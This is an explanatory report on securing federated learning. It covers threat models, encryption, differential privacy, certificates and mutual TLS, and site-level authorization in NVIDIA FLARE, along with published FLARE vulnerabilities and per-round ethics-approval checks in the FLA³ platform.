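# Security controls for federated learning: encrypted communication, access control and data provenance

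## Federated learning, its attackers and the three controls

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without gathering the data in one place. Each party trains the model on its own records and sends back only the resulting changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced the term in 2016 with mobile phones in mind, and Google has since used the method for word suggestions in its Gboard keyboard. Hospitals use it too. A report by the EU's data protection supervisor and Spain's data protection agency describes a brain-tumour model for which no single site had enough data (European Union, 2025).

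Federated learning lets each party keep its own records, which removes one large target for attackers, the central database. However, the model updates a party sends still depend on its records and can reveal some of them, and nobody outside can inspect the records to check that they are genuine. Engineers commonly propose three kinds of control in response: encrypting what the parties send, restricting who may take part and what they may do, and verifying where the training data came from.

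### One training round

The parties that hold data and train on it are the participants (research papers often say "clients"). A server, the coordinator, runs the process. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round into five steps:

1. The coordinator selects participants. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, charging and on wi-fi.
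2. The selected participants download the current model and a training program.
3. Each participant runs the program on its own data. The change that it computes to the model's parameters is its update.
4. The coordinator collects the updates and combines them into a sum or average, the aggregate.
5. The coordinator applies the aggregate to the model, and the next round starts from the result.

Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, train a model that has a single parameter, currently 100. Hospital A's records raise the parameter by 4, B's by 7 and C's by 9. The coordinator adds the three updates to get 20, then divides by three to get an average of 6.67. The parameter becomes 106.67, and all three hospitals receive the new model at the start of the next round.

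A real update is a list of thousands or millions of such numbers. Many systems give more weight to participants with more data. Some participants send the whole retrained model (104 in A's case) instead of the change. This makes no difference to security, since anyone who knows the old model can subtract it to get the change.

The three hospitals are an example of cross-silo federated learning, in which a few institutions take part. Cross-device federated learning runs on consumer devices. Avent and colleagues put cross-silo training at 2 to 100 participants and cross-device training at up to ten billion, of which a single round might use 50 to 5,000. The coordinator can identify each hospital, and a hospital can join every round. A phone will probably take part only once in a given training task, and the coordinator has no identifier for it. In each round, 5% or more of the phones drop out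 before they finish. A consortium of hospitals can therefore check each member's credentials, while a phone company has to decide what to accept from millions of devices whose owners it doesn't know.

The definition of federated learning has changed. Avent and colleagues' 2019 definition requires raw data to stay where it is. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition based on control instead, in which participants decide which computations may use their data and how anonymous the results must be. Under this definition, a phone could upload encrypted data to a server and still be doing federated learning.

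### Who might attack, and with what

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, released its *Federated Learning Deployment Guide* in July 2026 for projects among known organisations. The guide's security chapter, *Privacy and Security Controls*, matches seven risks with controls.

| Risk | Controls that GovTech proposes |
|---|---|
| Attacker on the network | Encrypted connections in which both ends prove their identity; few open network paths |
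| Unauthorised participant | A certificate for each participant, which the coordinator can revoke; identities in the logs |
| Curious coordinator | Secure aggregation, which shows the coordinator only the combined update |
| Inference from updates or the final model | Noise during training (differential privacy); tests for leakage; a record of the remaining risk |
| Malicious or poor-quality update | Monitoring of updates; averaging methods that resist outliers; rules for contributors |
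| Compromised software supply | Signed software packages; fixed versions; scans for known flaws |
| Misuse by operators | Minimal and temporary access rights; approval of changes; logs that nobody can edit |

Some of these rows name an attacker, and others name an attack that several attackers could carry out. For example, anyone who obtains an update can try to infer information from it. It helps to consider separately what each attacker can see and change.

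An outsider on the network sits between a hospital and the coordinator. *MedHE* (2025), a design for healthcare, describes one who uses a compromised router or surveillance at an internet provider to copy every message without altering any. On an unencrypted link, this attacker can read the updates 4, 7 and 9. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning for Next-Generation Underground Mine Safety* (2025) warns that an eavesdropper could work out a mine's mineral reserves or number of miners from its updates. A more active outsider can also alter messages. Changing C's 9 to 90 would raise the average from 6.67 to 33.67.

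The unauthorised joiner enters the training under an invented name or somebody else's. *FedPoP* (2025), a scheme for proving who contributed to a model, accounts for participants who impersonate one another and for people who claim credit for training they never did. The joiner receives the current model and can send back any update it likes. A fake fourth hospital that sends 40 raises the sum to 60 and the average to 15. In a Sybil attack, one attacker joins under many false identities and gains more weight in the average with each one.

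A curious coordinator, usually called honest-but-curious, runs the training correctly but studies everything that reaches the server. Unless the hospitals hide their updates, it sees 4, 7 and 9 separately in every round and knows which hospital sent each. According to Daly and colleagues, this attacker can store and analyse all the data the server receives, but cannot write new attack code and run it there. Storing and analysing the data may be enough for gradient inversion, the reconstruction of training data from an update. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) calls the honest-but-curious setting the assumption behind most deployed systems.

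A curious participant also follows the rules but sees less: its own data, its own update, and the model it receives in the rounds it joins. Hospital A still knows that it sent 4 and that the parameter moved by 6.67. By multiplying 6.67 by three and subtracting its own 4, A learns that the other two sent a total of 16. If A and B share their updates with each other, they can work out that C sent exactly 9. With thousands of participants, this subtraction reveals little about any one of them, but a participant can extract information from the shared model in other ways. The attacker in *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) is a participant who trains a generator, a network that produces synthetic examples, against a copy of the shared model.

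A malicious participant sees the same things but breaks the rules. It can train on false records, or skip the training and make up a number. If C sends −11 instead of 9, it cancels the updates from A and B, and the model stays at 100. These attacks are called poisoning. They don't require a stolen identity, because a hospital authorized to take part can send −11 itself.

The last attacker is an insider at the organisation that runs the coordinator's server, such as an administrator with full rights on it. Avent and colleagues include anyone who has such rights, whether through their job or a break-in. The insider sees everything the curious coordinator sees and can also change the program to switch off a privacy step, replace the aggregate, fill a round with fake participants, or send one hospital an altered model that reveals more about its data. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion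 Attacks in Federated Learning* sets altered models aside as a separate problem, partly because participants can sometimes spot them by inspecting the models they receive.

Researchers disagree about whom to trust. *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) defends against the coordinator but treats every participant as honest, arguing that organisations under privacy law have little reason to cheat. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (2026) considers large systems, where regulators watch the company that runs the server and the participants may be anonymous. Its main analysis therefore assumes that participants may conspire with each other but the coordinator does not, though an appendix also covers a coordinator that pools its knowledge with all participants but one.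 Both papers base their trust assumptions on incentives, which don't account for an outsider breaking into a law-abiding hospital's computer.

### The three controls

Encrypted communication hides messages from people who lack the key. In its basic form, it protects the link between each participant and the coordinator, so an eavesdropper gets only scrambled data. The coordinator still decrypts the messages and reads the individual updates, 4, 7 and 9. Other methods hide these updates from the coordinator as well. In secure aggregation, participants mask their updates so that the masks cancel in the sum, and the coordinator learns only the total, 20. Alternatively, a trusted execution environment (TEE) can add the updates. A TEE is a hardware-isolated area of a computer, designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading its memory.

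Access control combines authentication, which establishes who a person or machine is, with authorisation, which decides what they may do. A coordinator might check that a message comes from hospital A, then look up whether A may submit updates, start a training job or download the finished model. NVIDIA, which makes the widely used federated learning framework FLARE, includes role-based permissions and limits on computing resources in access control. The same rules can apply to the people who run the coordinator. GovTech wants them to have only the rights they need for the task, and only when they need them.

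Data provenance is the record of where data came from and what people did to it afterwards. For a set of scans, it might name the clinic, the machine, the terms of the patients' consent and each cleaning step. A team that trains on pooled data can compare the sources and look for oddities. The European Union report notes that a federated project cannot do this and may struggle even to judge whether a source is credible. The indirect substitutes it describes are to ask participants for summary statistics or to test whether the model improves with a given participant's update. Provenance controls attach evidence to the data itself, as a signed record or, in newer research, a cryptographic proof that an update came from an approved dataset. GovTech's table has no row for the origin of training data, and the closest row covers malicious or poor-quality updates.

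### Encryption, hashes, signatures and certificates

All three controls use the same few tools. One is encryption, which uses a key to turn readable data into ciphertext that is unreadable without the matching key. Encryption in transit protects data as it crosses a network. The standard protocol for this is Transport Layer Security (TLS), which also secures ordinary websites. Encryption at rest protects stored data, so a thief who takes a hospital's disk cannot read the records on it.

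Encrypting data in use is harder, because a normal program has to decrypt numbers before it can add them. TEEs address this by making the data readable only inside the isolated area. Homomorphic encryption instead allows arithmetic on ciphertexts, so a coordinator can add an encrypted 4, 7 and 9 and obtain an encrypted 20 that it cannot read. Someone must hold the key that decrypts the result. In the design of *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning*, a leader generates the keys and gives the secret key to every participant but not to the coordinator. A single participant could undo the protection by passing it on, so the paper assumes that nobody does. Abouelmagd and Hilal (2025), in *Emerging Paradigms for Securing Federated Learning Systems*, identify heavy computation as the main drawback of homomorphic encryption, especially for small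 devices.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which serves as the file's fingerprint. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing one digit in one patient record produces a completely different one. With a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a feasible way to construct two files with the same hash. A hospital can therefore publish the hash of a dataset today and let an auditor confirm next year that the dataset has not changed. However, a bare hash does not hide small or guessable data. Anyone who suspects that A's update is a whole number below 100 can hash all the candidates and see which one matches. Mixing a long random number into the data before hashing prevents this. The resulting hash is a simple commitment, a short published value that fixes the data without revealing it.

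Digital signatures tie a message to a key. The signer has a private key, kept secret, and a public key that anyone may have. Hospital A hashes its message and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. The coordinator checks the signature with A's public key. If the check succeeds, someone with A's private key signed exactly this message, and nobody has altered it since. The check does not show that the message is true, because a false record can also carry a valid signature.

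The coordinator still has to know that the public key is really A's. It can check this with a certificate, a short document that states whose public key it is and is signed by a certificate authority that everyone in the project trusts. Certificates expire, and an authority can cancel one early by adding it to a revocation list, for instance when a hospital leaves the project or loses its private key. GovTech recommends that each participant node have its own certificate and that the coordinator reject unknown and revoked ones. It also advises against relying only on a list of permitted internet addresses. In mutual TLS, both ends of the connection present certificates.

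### Differential privacy

Encryption controls who can read a message, while differential privacy limits what even authorized readers can learn about any one person from a result. It does this by adding random noise, so that the result would look much the same with or without that person's data. Someone who studies the finished model then cannot tell with confidence whether a particular patient was in the training data.

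The definition makes "much the same" precise. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and a randomised algorithm M. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.11, so a result that had a 10% chance without a patient's data has at most about an 11% chance with it, plus δ. With ε = 1, the limit is about 27%, plus δ. δ (delta) is an allowance for results that exceed the limit set by ε, and designers make it tiny. A guarantee with δ = 0 is called "pure" differential privacy, and one with a positive δ is called "approximate".

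*An information theorist’s tour of differential privacy* (2025) restates the same limit in terms of an attacker who has to guess whether a patient was in the data. Such an attacker can raise false alarms or miss real cases, and the definition forces a trade between the two:

e^ε · (false-alarm rate) + (miss rate) ≥ 1 − δ.

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker who wrongly flags 5% of the patients who were not in the training data must miss at least 86% of those who were.

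To provide differential privacy, a system limits each contribution and then adds noise in proportion to the limit. If each hospital's update must be between -10 and 10, adding or removing a hospital changes the sum by at most 10, and noise of about that size makes the change hard to detect. With three hospitals and a sum of 20, the noise also obscures most of the signal. With 5,000 phones, the same noise shifts the average by only a few thousandths.

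A privacy guarantee must define what it counts as "one person's data". Avent and colleagues call privacy user-level when D and D′ differ by everything one participant holds, and note that many other guarantees cover a single record. For a phone with one owner, user-level privacy protects the owner. If the participants are hospitals, it would hide all of one hospital's data, while a single-record guarantee hides one entry in one patient's file.

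Who adds the noise also matters. In GovTech's reference system, each hospital adds it before sending its update. Google's coordinator added it centrally for more than thirty Gboard language models, so the guarantee holds only if the server adds the noise correctly. Daly and colleagues report values of ε from 0.994 to 13.69 for those models, with δ at one in ten billion. e^ε is 2.7 at the lower end and roughly 880,000 at the upper end, where the inequality alone rules out very little.

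GovTech sets no threshold for ε and asks each project to calculate and justify its own value. NIST, the US standards institute, sees the lack of standards as an obstacle to using differential privacy well, and gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes re-identification impossible. The institute's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) gives advice on how to assess such promises.

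## Certificates, encrypted links and site permissions in NVIDIA FLARE

NVIDIA FLARE is an open-source framework for federated learning among institutions such as hospitals and banks. A FLARE project has a coordinator, which NVIDIA calls the FL server, and a client program at each site. Researchers and administrators use a console to submit jobs. A job is a package of settings, sometimes with code, that determines what the sites train and how. Usually, the server averages the sites' model updates and stores the finished model. NVIDIA's *Security FAQ* also describes a "swarm" mode, in which a randomly selected site does the averaging in each round.

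FLARE relies mainly on encrypted links and access control. Both depend on the certificates that a hospital receives when it joins.

### How a hospital gets its certificate

Suppose hospital A is joining a new project. The project admin first sets up a private certificate authority. As NVIDIA's *Identity Security* describes, a provisioning tool creates a root certificate, which every participant must trust, and uses it to issue all the other certificates. The tool then produces a password-protected startup kit for each server, site and user. Hospital A's kit contains the root certificate and A's own certificate and private key. The root authority also signs each file in the kit so that A can detect tampering.

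The project admin sends the kit to hospital A's org admin, who manages the hospital's site, and should send the password by a different route. Anyone who obtains both can connect as hospital A. The certificate expires within 360 days, which limits how long a thief can use it. The project admin is also a risk because they generated A's private key and may have kept a copy. NVIDIA acknowledges that the whole scheme's security depends on the people who handle the kits.

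Version 2.8.0 of FLARE added a procedure that keeps the private key at the hospital. NVIDIA's *Distributed Provisioning* sets out the steps:

1. The hospital's administrator runs a command that generates a private key and a certificate request. The private key stays on the hospital's machine.
2. The administrator sends the request to the project admin.
3. The project admin approves it and returns a signed package with A's certificate, the root certificate and the server's address.
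4. The project admin sends the root certificate's fingerprint, a SHA-256 hash, through a separate trusted channel. A phone call would do.
5. The hospital's software compares this fingerprint with the root certificate in the package, then builds the startup kit.

Comparing the fingerprint protects against an attacker who intercepts the package and substitutes one from a fake authority. The signatures in the fake package would be consistent with one another, so without the comparison A would trust the attacker's server. The comparison is optional, and if the administrator skips it, the software checks only that the package is consistent and matches A's private key.

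Distributed provisioning, which keeps private keys local, doesn't directly support homomorphic encryption or confidential computing (FLARE's name for running jobs inside TEEs). Both can hide updates from the coordinator, but they need matching settings at every site. NVIDIA directs projects that use either one to the older, central procedure, in which the project admin generates everyone's keys.

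With either procedure, whoever controls the root authority's private key can issue a valid certificate to a hospital that doesn't exist, or to a fake server. This is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's statement about FLARE's design that "no single point of compromise can affect the entire system", although the statement is true of the permissions that each site sets for itself.

### The mutual TLS handshake

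When hospital A starts its client program, the program connects to the FLARE server, using mutual TLS by default. The client and server must prove their identities to each other and agree on a session key to encrypt their messages.

In TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, the session key normally comes from a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each end picks a secret number, computes a public number from it and sends only the public one. Here is a toy version, in which both ends work with powers of 5 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 23:

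- The hospital picks the secret 3. Since 5³ = 125 leaves a remainder of 10, it sends 10.
- The server picks the secret 7. Since 5⁷ = 78,125 leaves a remainder of 17, it sends 17.
- The hospital raises the server's 17 to the power of 3 and gets a remainder of 14.
- The server raises the hospital's 10 to the power of 7 and also gets 14.

An eavesdropper sees 10 and 17 but neither secret. With numbers this small, it could find the secrets by trying every possibility. Real exchanges use numbers so large that nobody knows a feasible way to work back to the secrets with today's computers. Both ends then derive the session keys by hashing the shared result together with the messages they have sent so far. They pick new secrets for each connection, so someone who steals A's private key next year cannot use it to decrypt traffic recorded today.

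The key exchange alone doesn't establish who is at the other end. An attacker on the network could agree on one key with Hospital A and another with the server, then read everything while passing it along. To prevent this, the server sends its certificate and signs a hash of the handshake so far with its private key. The hospital checks that the project's root authority issued the certificate, that it has not expired, that it names the right server and that the signature matches the public key in it. The hospital then sends its own certificate and signature, and the server checks them against the same root. Because each signature covers the public numbers from this handshake, an attacker cannot reuse one from a different connection. If a check fails, the connection closes.

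Ordinary websites use one-way TLS, in which only the server has to present a certificate. In P2PFL, another framework, participants connect directly to each other. Its documentation, *Communication Encryption with Mutual TLS*, warns that one-way checks would leave such a network open to impersonation and unauthorised participants. FLARE allows one-way TLS and an unencrypted "clear" mode. Mutual TLS is the default, according to NVIDIA's *Communication Security*, but the sample project file in the distributed provisioning guide and NVIDIA's *Cert Command* specifies one-way TLS. If a project copies the sample without changing this line, the hospital doesn't have to present a certificate when it connects to the server.

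Such a project can still check who is sending messages, because FLARE adds a login on top of TLS. The client program logs in with the credentials from its startup kit, and the server gives it a token and a signature. Since version 2.5, FLARE has required every later message to carry the client's name, token and signature, which the server validates each time. This matters most when messages pass through other machines and the server never completes a TLS handshake with the hospital itself. Anyone who copies a token might be able to send messages in the hospital's name, so NVIDIA tells sites never to share tokens. Version 2.8.0 also ties each token to its origin, which should make a stolen one harder to use from elsewhere.

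### From the hospital's memory to the coordinator's

Hospital A can now train the model and send its update, the 4 from the earlier example. A real update is a structure of many numbers with names and types. A's program has to serialise this structure, or turn it into a string of bytes, before sending it. The server reverses the process when the bytes arrive.

FLARE is written in Python, whose built-in tool for deserialisation, pickle, can be dangerous. A pickle file can contain instructions as well as data, and Python may run them while loading the file, so a malicious sender can take over the receiving machine. FLARE instead uses its own FLARE Object Serializer (FOBS), which accepts only types of object that a developer has registered in advance. NVIDIA presents FOBS as a protection against code execution and tampering.

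After serialisation, TLS encrypts the bytes with the session key and attaches a check value so that the server can detect any alteration. An eavesdropper can still see when a hospital connects and roughly how much data it sends.

TLS protects updates only until they are decrypted. With mutual TLS, the server decrypts them, and any proxy (a relay machine) in between must pass the traffic through without decrypting it. With one-way TLS, a project can instead let the proxy decrypt the traffic and forward it unencrypted to a server that runs in clear mode. NVIDIA intends this setup for cases where something else already protects the link between proxy and server. Otherwise, anyone with access to that link can read the updates.

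In all of these setups, the server can read each hospital's update. NVIDIA's *Site Policy Management* says data privacy protection aims to prevent the server from reconstructing the data behind a site's results. A project that doesn't trust its coordinator needs to use homomorphic encryption, run the server in a TEE, or have sites alter their updates before sending them.

### Permissions that each site enforces

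A FLARE job can use a hospital's GPUs, read its training data and, if the hospital allows it, run code written by outsiders. Each hospital therefore needs rules about whose jobs it accepts.

FLARE assigns every user one of four roles. Each project has a single project admin, who provisions the participants and manages the server. An org admin manages the sites of one organisation. A lead researcher runs studies, and a member researcher helps prepare a site or observes. A user's certificate contains the role, but a project with several studies can give a user a different role in each, as NVIDIA's *Terminologies and Roles* explains.

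Each site sets what each role may do there in a policy file, `authorization.json`, which the site's own client program enforces. Until 2022, the server enforced one central policy for everyone, so a hospital had to rely on another organisation to protect its machines. NVIDIA's *Federated Authorization* describes the change, made in version 2.2.1. The server now forwards commands meant for the sites without checking them against a policy, and each site decides whether to carry them out. When a new hospital joins, the others don't have to update their files.

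NVIDIA supplies a sample policy. It lets the project admin do everything, and gives the other roles these rights at a site:

| Right | Org admin | Lead researcher | Member researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit jobs | No | Yes | Only if from the site's organisation or another named organisation, or a named person |
| Include custom code in a job | No | Only at own organisation's sites | No |
| View status and job lists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
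| Operate the site, for example restart it | Only at own organisation's sites | Only at own organisation's sites | No |
| Run remote shell commands | Only at own organisation's sites | Only to list folders or search files, at own organisation's sites | No |

The program first checks each request for a rule about that exact command and role. If there is none, it checks for a rule about the command's category. If it finds neither, it refuses the request. A lead researcher can therefore list folders at their own hospital even though the policy bans shell commands as a category. Org admins get a "no" for including custom code because the sample has no rule that would allow it.

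NVIDIA says member researchers cannot submit jobs, but the sample allows some of them to do so. A hospital that reads only the role descriptions could therefore misjudge what its own policy permits. It should also decide whether it wants the project admin to have every right on its machines, including remote shell commands that print the contents of files. A site can turn these commands off altogether.

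Commands to download, copy or delete a job run only on the server, and NVIDIA notes that a site's rules about them have no effect. Hospital A can refuse to train a model, but once it has taken part, its policy file cannot restrict who downloads the result.

Hospitals that want checks the policy file can't express, such as a lookup in their own staff database, can write a plug-in. If no plug-in records a decision, FLARE treats the operation as allowed, which is the reverse of the policy file's default. A plug-in that fails silently could therefore let a request through.

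### One job at three hospitals

Suppose a lead researcher at hospital A submits a job with custom code for preparing scans to hospitals A, B and C. A and B use the sample policy. C has a stricter policy and accepts jobs only from its own researchers. The server's policy allows both the job and the code.

When the researcher submits the job, the server confirms that a lead researcher may submit jobs, then stores the job. FLARE doesn't consult the hospitals yet, partly because some may be offline and partly because a job can be open to whichever sites are available when it starts.

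When the job's turn comes, the server and all three hospitals check whether this researcher may submit jobs. Since the job contains custom code, they also check whether the researcher may include it.

- Hospital A accepts. A lead researcher may submit jobs, and this one belongs to A's own organisation, so the custom code is allowed as well.
- Hospital B refuses. It would take a job from any lead researcher, but it runs custom code only from its own.
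- Hospital C refuses because the researcher works elsewhere. The code makes no difference.

The researcher learns of the refusals only at this point, perhaps long after submitting the job. If they remove the custom code and use FLARE's standard components, hospital B's policy will allow the job, but hospital C's still won't.

The server cannot overrule B or C. This protects the two hospitals from jobs sent by an intruder who takes over the coordinator, unless the intruder also has the credentials of a user they trust. The intruder can still read the updates that hospitals send voluntarily.

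### Privacy filters, code checks and logs

A hospital can filter its own updates to reduce what they reveal to the server. In older versions of FLARE, only the researcher who wrote a job could specify filters. NVIDIA points out that researchers may have little interest in protecting a hospital's data, while the org admin has a reason to protect it. Org admins can now use a second policy file, `privacy.json`, to apply filters to every job in a given "scope". A project might have a public scope for trial runs on published datasets and a private scope for patient records.

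For the private scope, NVIDIA's sample file includes a differential privacy filter with ε set to 0.2. The site's filters run before any that the job specifies, so the job can add protection but can't remove the hospital's. If a job names a scope that the hospital hasn't defined, the hospital rejects it. Because the differential privacy filter runs on every update that the site returns, the privacy loss adds up over the rounds. A project has to calculate the total before comparing it with the values for Google's keyboard models, which are higher than 0.2.

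These filters are not on by default. The startup kit contains only a sample of `privacy.json`, and a site that never creates the real file applies no privacy control. A hospital could therefore have certificates, mutual TLS and a careful authorisation policy, and still send raw updates to the server.

Filters also act only on results that pass through FLARE, so a malicious component in a job could read patient records and try to send them out by another route. NVIDIA's *Unsafe Component Detection* describes a check for jobs without custom code. Each site has a list of approved components, and FLARE refuses to build anything that isn't on it, even if a job's author has hidden it inside another component's settings. For example, a job cannot load the standard Python class that starts other programs. The list that comes with new startup kits leaves out the classes that define models and their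 training methods, so a site has to review and add those it needs. Kits from before this policy may have no list, and after an upgrade, jobs without custom code fail at sites with no list until someone adds one.

If a hospital allows a job to bring custom code, FLARE skips the list, since permission to run custom code already covers loading unlisted components. The hospital's policy file therefore determines whether the list applies. NVIDIA advises sites not to treat the list as a substitute for reviewing jobs, running them with few rights and isolating them from the rest of the computer. According to NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.8.0*, a site can isolate each job in its own container, a sealed-off environment that holds only the datasets for the relevant study.

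FLARE also keeps audit logs. NVIDIA's *Auditing* describes a text file, on the server and at each site, with one line for each user command or important job event. A line can contain the time, user, action and job. When a server event leads to an event at a hospital, the hospital's line also includes the server event's identifier, so an auditor can match the two logs. If the server sent hospital A an unexpected task, A would have its own evidence of this. But an administrator could easily change an ordinary text file, so a hospital that wants the uneditable logs recommended in GovTech's guide would have to copy the entries to a separate, protected system.

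### Flaws in the controls

All of this assumes the software works as documented. Researchers and vendors publish known flaws in the CVE list, a public catalogue run by the US non-profit MITRE, and usually rate their severity from 0 to 10. The table lists six flaws in FLARE and one in vantage6, another open-source platform for federated learning.

| Flaw | Severity | What the attacker needs | Fix | Known exploitation |
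|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-31604: certificate module | 9.8 | Network access | FLARE 2.1.2 | None in the advisory |
| GHSA-hrf3-622q-8366: loading of settings files | 9.8 | Network access | Safe loading function | None in the advisory |
| CVE-2022-34668: pickle | 9.8 | Network access | FLARE 2.1.4 | None in the advisory |
| CVE-2023-23930: pickle in vantage6 | No score from NVD | Not specified | vantage6 4.0.0, or JSON format | None in the record |
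| CVE-2026-24178: dashboard | 9.8 | Network access, no login | FLARE 2.7.2 | None on 29 April 2026 |
| CVE-2026-24186: FOBS | 8.8 | Limited access rights | FLARE 2.7.2 | None on 29 April 2026 |
| CVE-2026-24204: file paths | 6.5 | Limited access rights | FLARE 2.7.2 | None in CISA's assessment |

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, assessed the 2026 flaws. NVIDIA disclosed them on 28 April 2026, so the two assessments that carry dates cover only the first day after disclosure.

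Five of the seven flaws involve deserialisation. The most awkward is CVE-2022-31604. According to GitLab's *CVE-2022-31604* (2022), FLARE's certificate module used pickle to transport the certificate authority's credentials, which mutual TLS depends on, and an attacker without an account might have been able to run code through it. An attacker who controlled the module could have undermined the encryption itself, and stronger encryption would not have fixed the flaw.

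The other two flaws from 2022 had the same possible consequences. According to OSV's *GHSA-hrf3-622q-8366* (2022), FLARE loaded YAML settings files with an unsafe function although a safe one existed. OSV's *CVE-2022-34668* (2022) again involves pickle. Pickle was also the default in vantage6 until version 4.0.0, which affected everyone who posted tasks with the default setting, according to NVD's *CVE-2023-23930* (2023), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. Users who couldn't upgrade could switch to JSON, a format that holds only data.

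FOBS was meant to end this kind of problem in FLARE, but MITRE's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026) reports that a malicious FOBS message could also lead to code execution. The attacker needs some access rights, so certificates and logins keep strangers out, but they don't stop a dishonest participant or a thief with a stolen startup kit. TLS would deliver the malicious message intact, because it protects whatever an authenticated sender sends. If the receiving machine is the coordinator, the attacker's code might read every hospital's decrypted updates. Role checks would help little, because they apply to commands that users give through FLARE, not to code already running inside the program.

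The dashboard flaw let attackers bypass access control without logging in. The dashboard is an optional website where the project admin approves users and sites, and where they download their startup kits. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026) classifies the problem as "authorization bypass through user-controlled key". Here "key" means an identifier that a visitor supplies in a request, such as a user number, rather than a cryptographic key. In flaws of this class, the software uses the identifier to find a record without checking whether the visitor is allowed to access it.

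Encryption would not have prevented an attack, since an attacker can open an encrypted connection to the dashboard like anyone else. Keeping the dashboard off the public internet would have reduced the number of people who could attack it. MITRE's record lists privilege escalation, data tampering and code execution among the possible results, but does not specify whether an attacker could approve a fake hospital or download a real one's kit. If either was possible, the attacker could have obtained a valid certificate and passed the mutual TLS handshake.

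CVE-2026-24204 is a path traversal flaw, in which an attacker supplies a file path that leads outside the folder to which the software should confine them. FLARE did not properly validate input, and this could expose files. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24204* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw as medium severity. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-24204* (2026) repeats CISA's finding of no exploitation, and stack.watch's *NVIDIA Flare SDK Improper Input Validation Path Traversal (CVE-2026-24204)* (2026) estimates a 0.04% chance of exploitation within 30 days. Encryption would not have stopped this attack either, because the attacker is a user with a legitimate connection. FLARE had an earlier flaw of the same type, which Snyk's *nvflare@2.1.0 vulnerabilities* lists as fixed in version 2.1.1.

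Before the April disclosures, stack.watch's *NVIDIA Nvflare* listed three published flaws in FLARE for 2022 and none for 2023 to 2025. Three more then appeared on one day. The gap may reflect how few people were examining the code, so a hospital shouldn't treat a short list of known flaws as proof of safety.

NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026) lists version 2.7.2 or later as the fix for all three 2026 flaws. Version 2.8.0 made further changes to deserialisation, path checks and the dashboard. Each hospital installs FLARE on its own machines, so upgrading the coordinator doesn't upgrade the client programs. The project admin has to make sure every site installs the new version too.

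## Deciding who may join a study and for how long

A hospital's certificate identifies it to the coordinator. To take part in a medical study, the hospital usually also needs an ethics committee's approval and a data-sharing agreement, each of which covers one study for a limited time. A FLARE certificate can remain valid after both expire. FLARE checks a researcher's rights when a job starts, but the job may run for many rounds. If a hospital's approval lapses while the job is running, these checks don't stop the hospital from sending updates.

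Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026), in *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*, argue that such a lapse could invalidate a whole study. Under laws such as the EU's GDPR, they say, computing on patient records after an approval expires is unauthorised processing, even if the records never leave the hospital. Their platform, FLA³, queries a policy service in every round. A second design from 2026 instead gives participants signed, short-lived tokens that a gateway checks on every request.

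### Roles and attributes

A role-based rule, such as "participants may train", depends only on the requester's role. An attribute-based rule can also depend on other attributes, such as the study, the date and the status of the hospital's approval.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C are training a model together, and B's ethics approval expires at midnight on 30 June. Round 40 ends that afternoon and round 41 takes place the next morning. Under the role-based rule, the coordinator accepts B's update in both rounds unless an administrator removes B's participant role overnight. An attribute-based rule that requires a current approval excludes B from round 41 automatically. If the three updates are again 4, 7 and 9, the average in round 41 is then 6.5 instead of 6.67.

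FLA³ uses a rule of this kind. A hospital n may carry out action a in study σ at time t if

t < expiry(σ), and n ∈ members(σ), and t < expiry(n, σ), and role(n) allows a.

A hospital may act in a study only if the study is still open, the hospital belongs to it, the hospital's own membership is current, and its role permits the action. Participants may train and evaluate the model, while observers may only evaluate it. The formula gives each hospital a single role, although the paper also describes hospitals that participate in one study and observe another. A project that wants to allow this has to store a hospital's role separately for each study.

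### A policy check in every round

FLA³ extends Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning. When hospital B asks to join a study, the process runs as follows:

1. B's gateway program connects to the coordinator over mutual TLS and presents the hospital's certificate. B always opens the connection, since hospital networks often block incoming ones.
2. The coordinator sends the hospital's identity, the requested action, the study and the time to a policy engine on the same server.
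3. The engine applies the rule, which the project has written in XACML, a standard language for access policies. If an attribute is missing or the evaluation fails, the coordinator refuses the request.
4. The engine logs the attributes and the decision. If the operator has set up a signing key, it also signs the record.
5. If the answer is yes, B starts a short-lived training program for this study.

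The coordinator makes this check when B's gateway registers, when B joins the study, and in every round before it combines the updates. It leaves out any hospital that fails.

Access therefore ends automatically on the recorded date. The engine compares the clock with that date and does not contact the ethics committee, so if the committee suspends an approval early, B can continue until the project's staff hear about it and change the record. People also write the policies by hand from the regulations and can make mistakes, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

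B's approval could also expire while B is training. The check before aggregation would keep B's update out of the model, but B's computers would already have worked on patient records without approval, which the rule is supposed to prevent. A project could reduce this risk by setting the recorded expiry slightly earlier than the real one, by at least the length of a round.

FLA³ also moves power back to the coordinator, because its engine runs only on the server, whereas each FLARE site enforces its own policy file. An insider at the server could skip the check or alter the membership list. The signatures in the log would expose later changes to a record, but an insider who controls the signing key could sign a false one, and signing each record does not by itself expose deletions. Hospitals could protect themselves by keeping their own copies of the log.

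### How FLA³ performed

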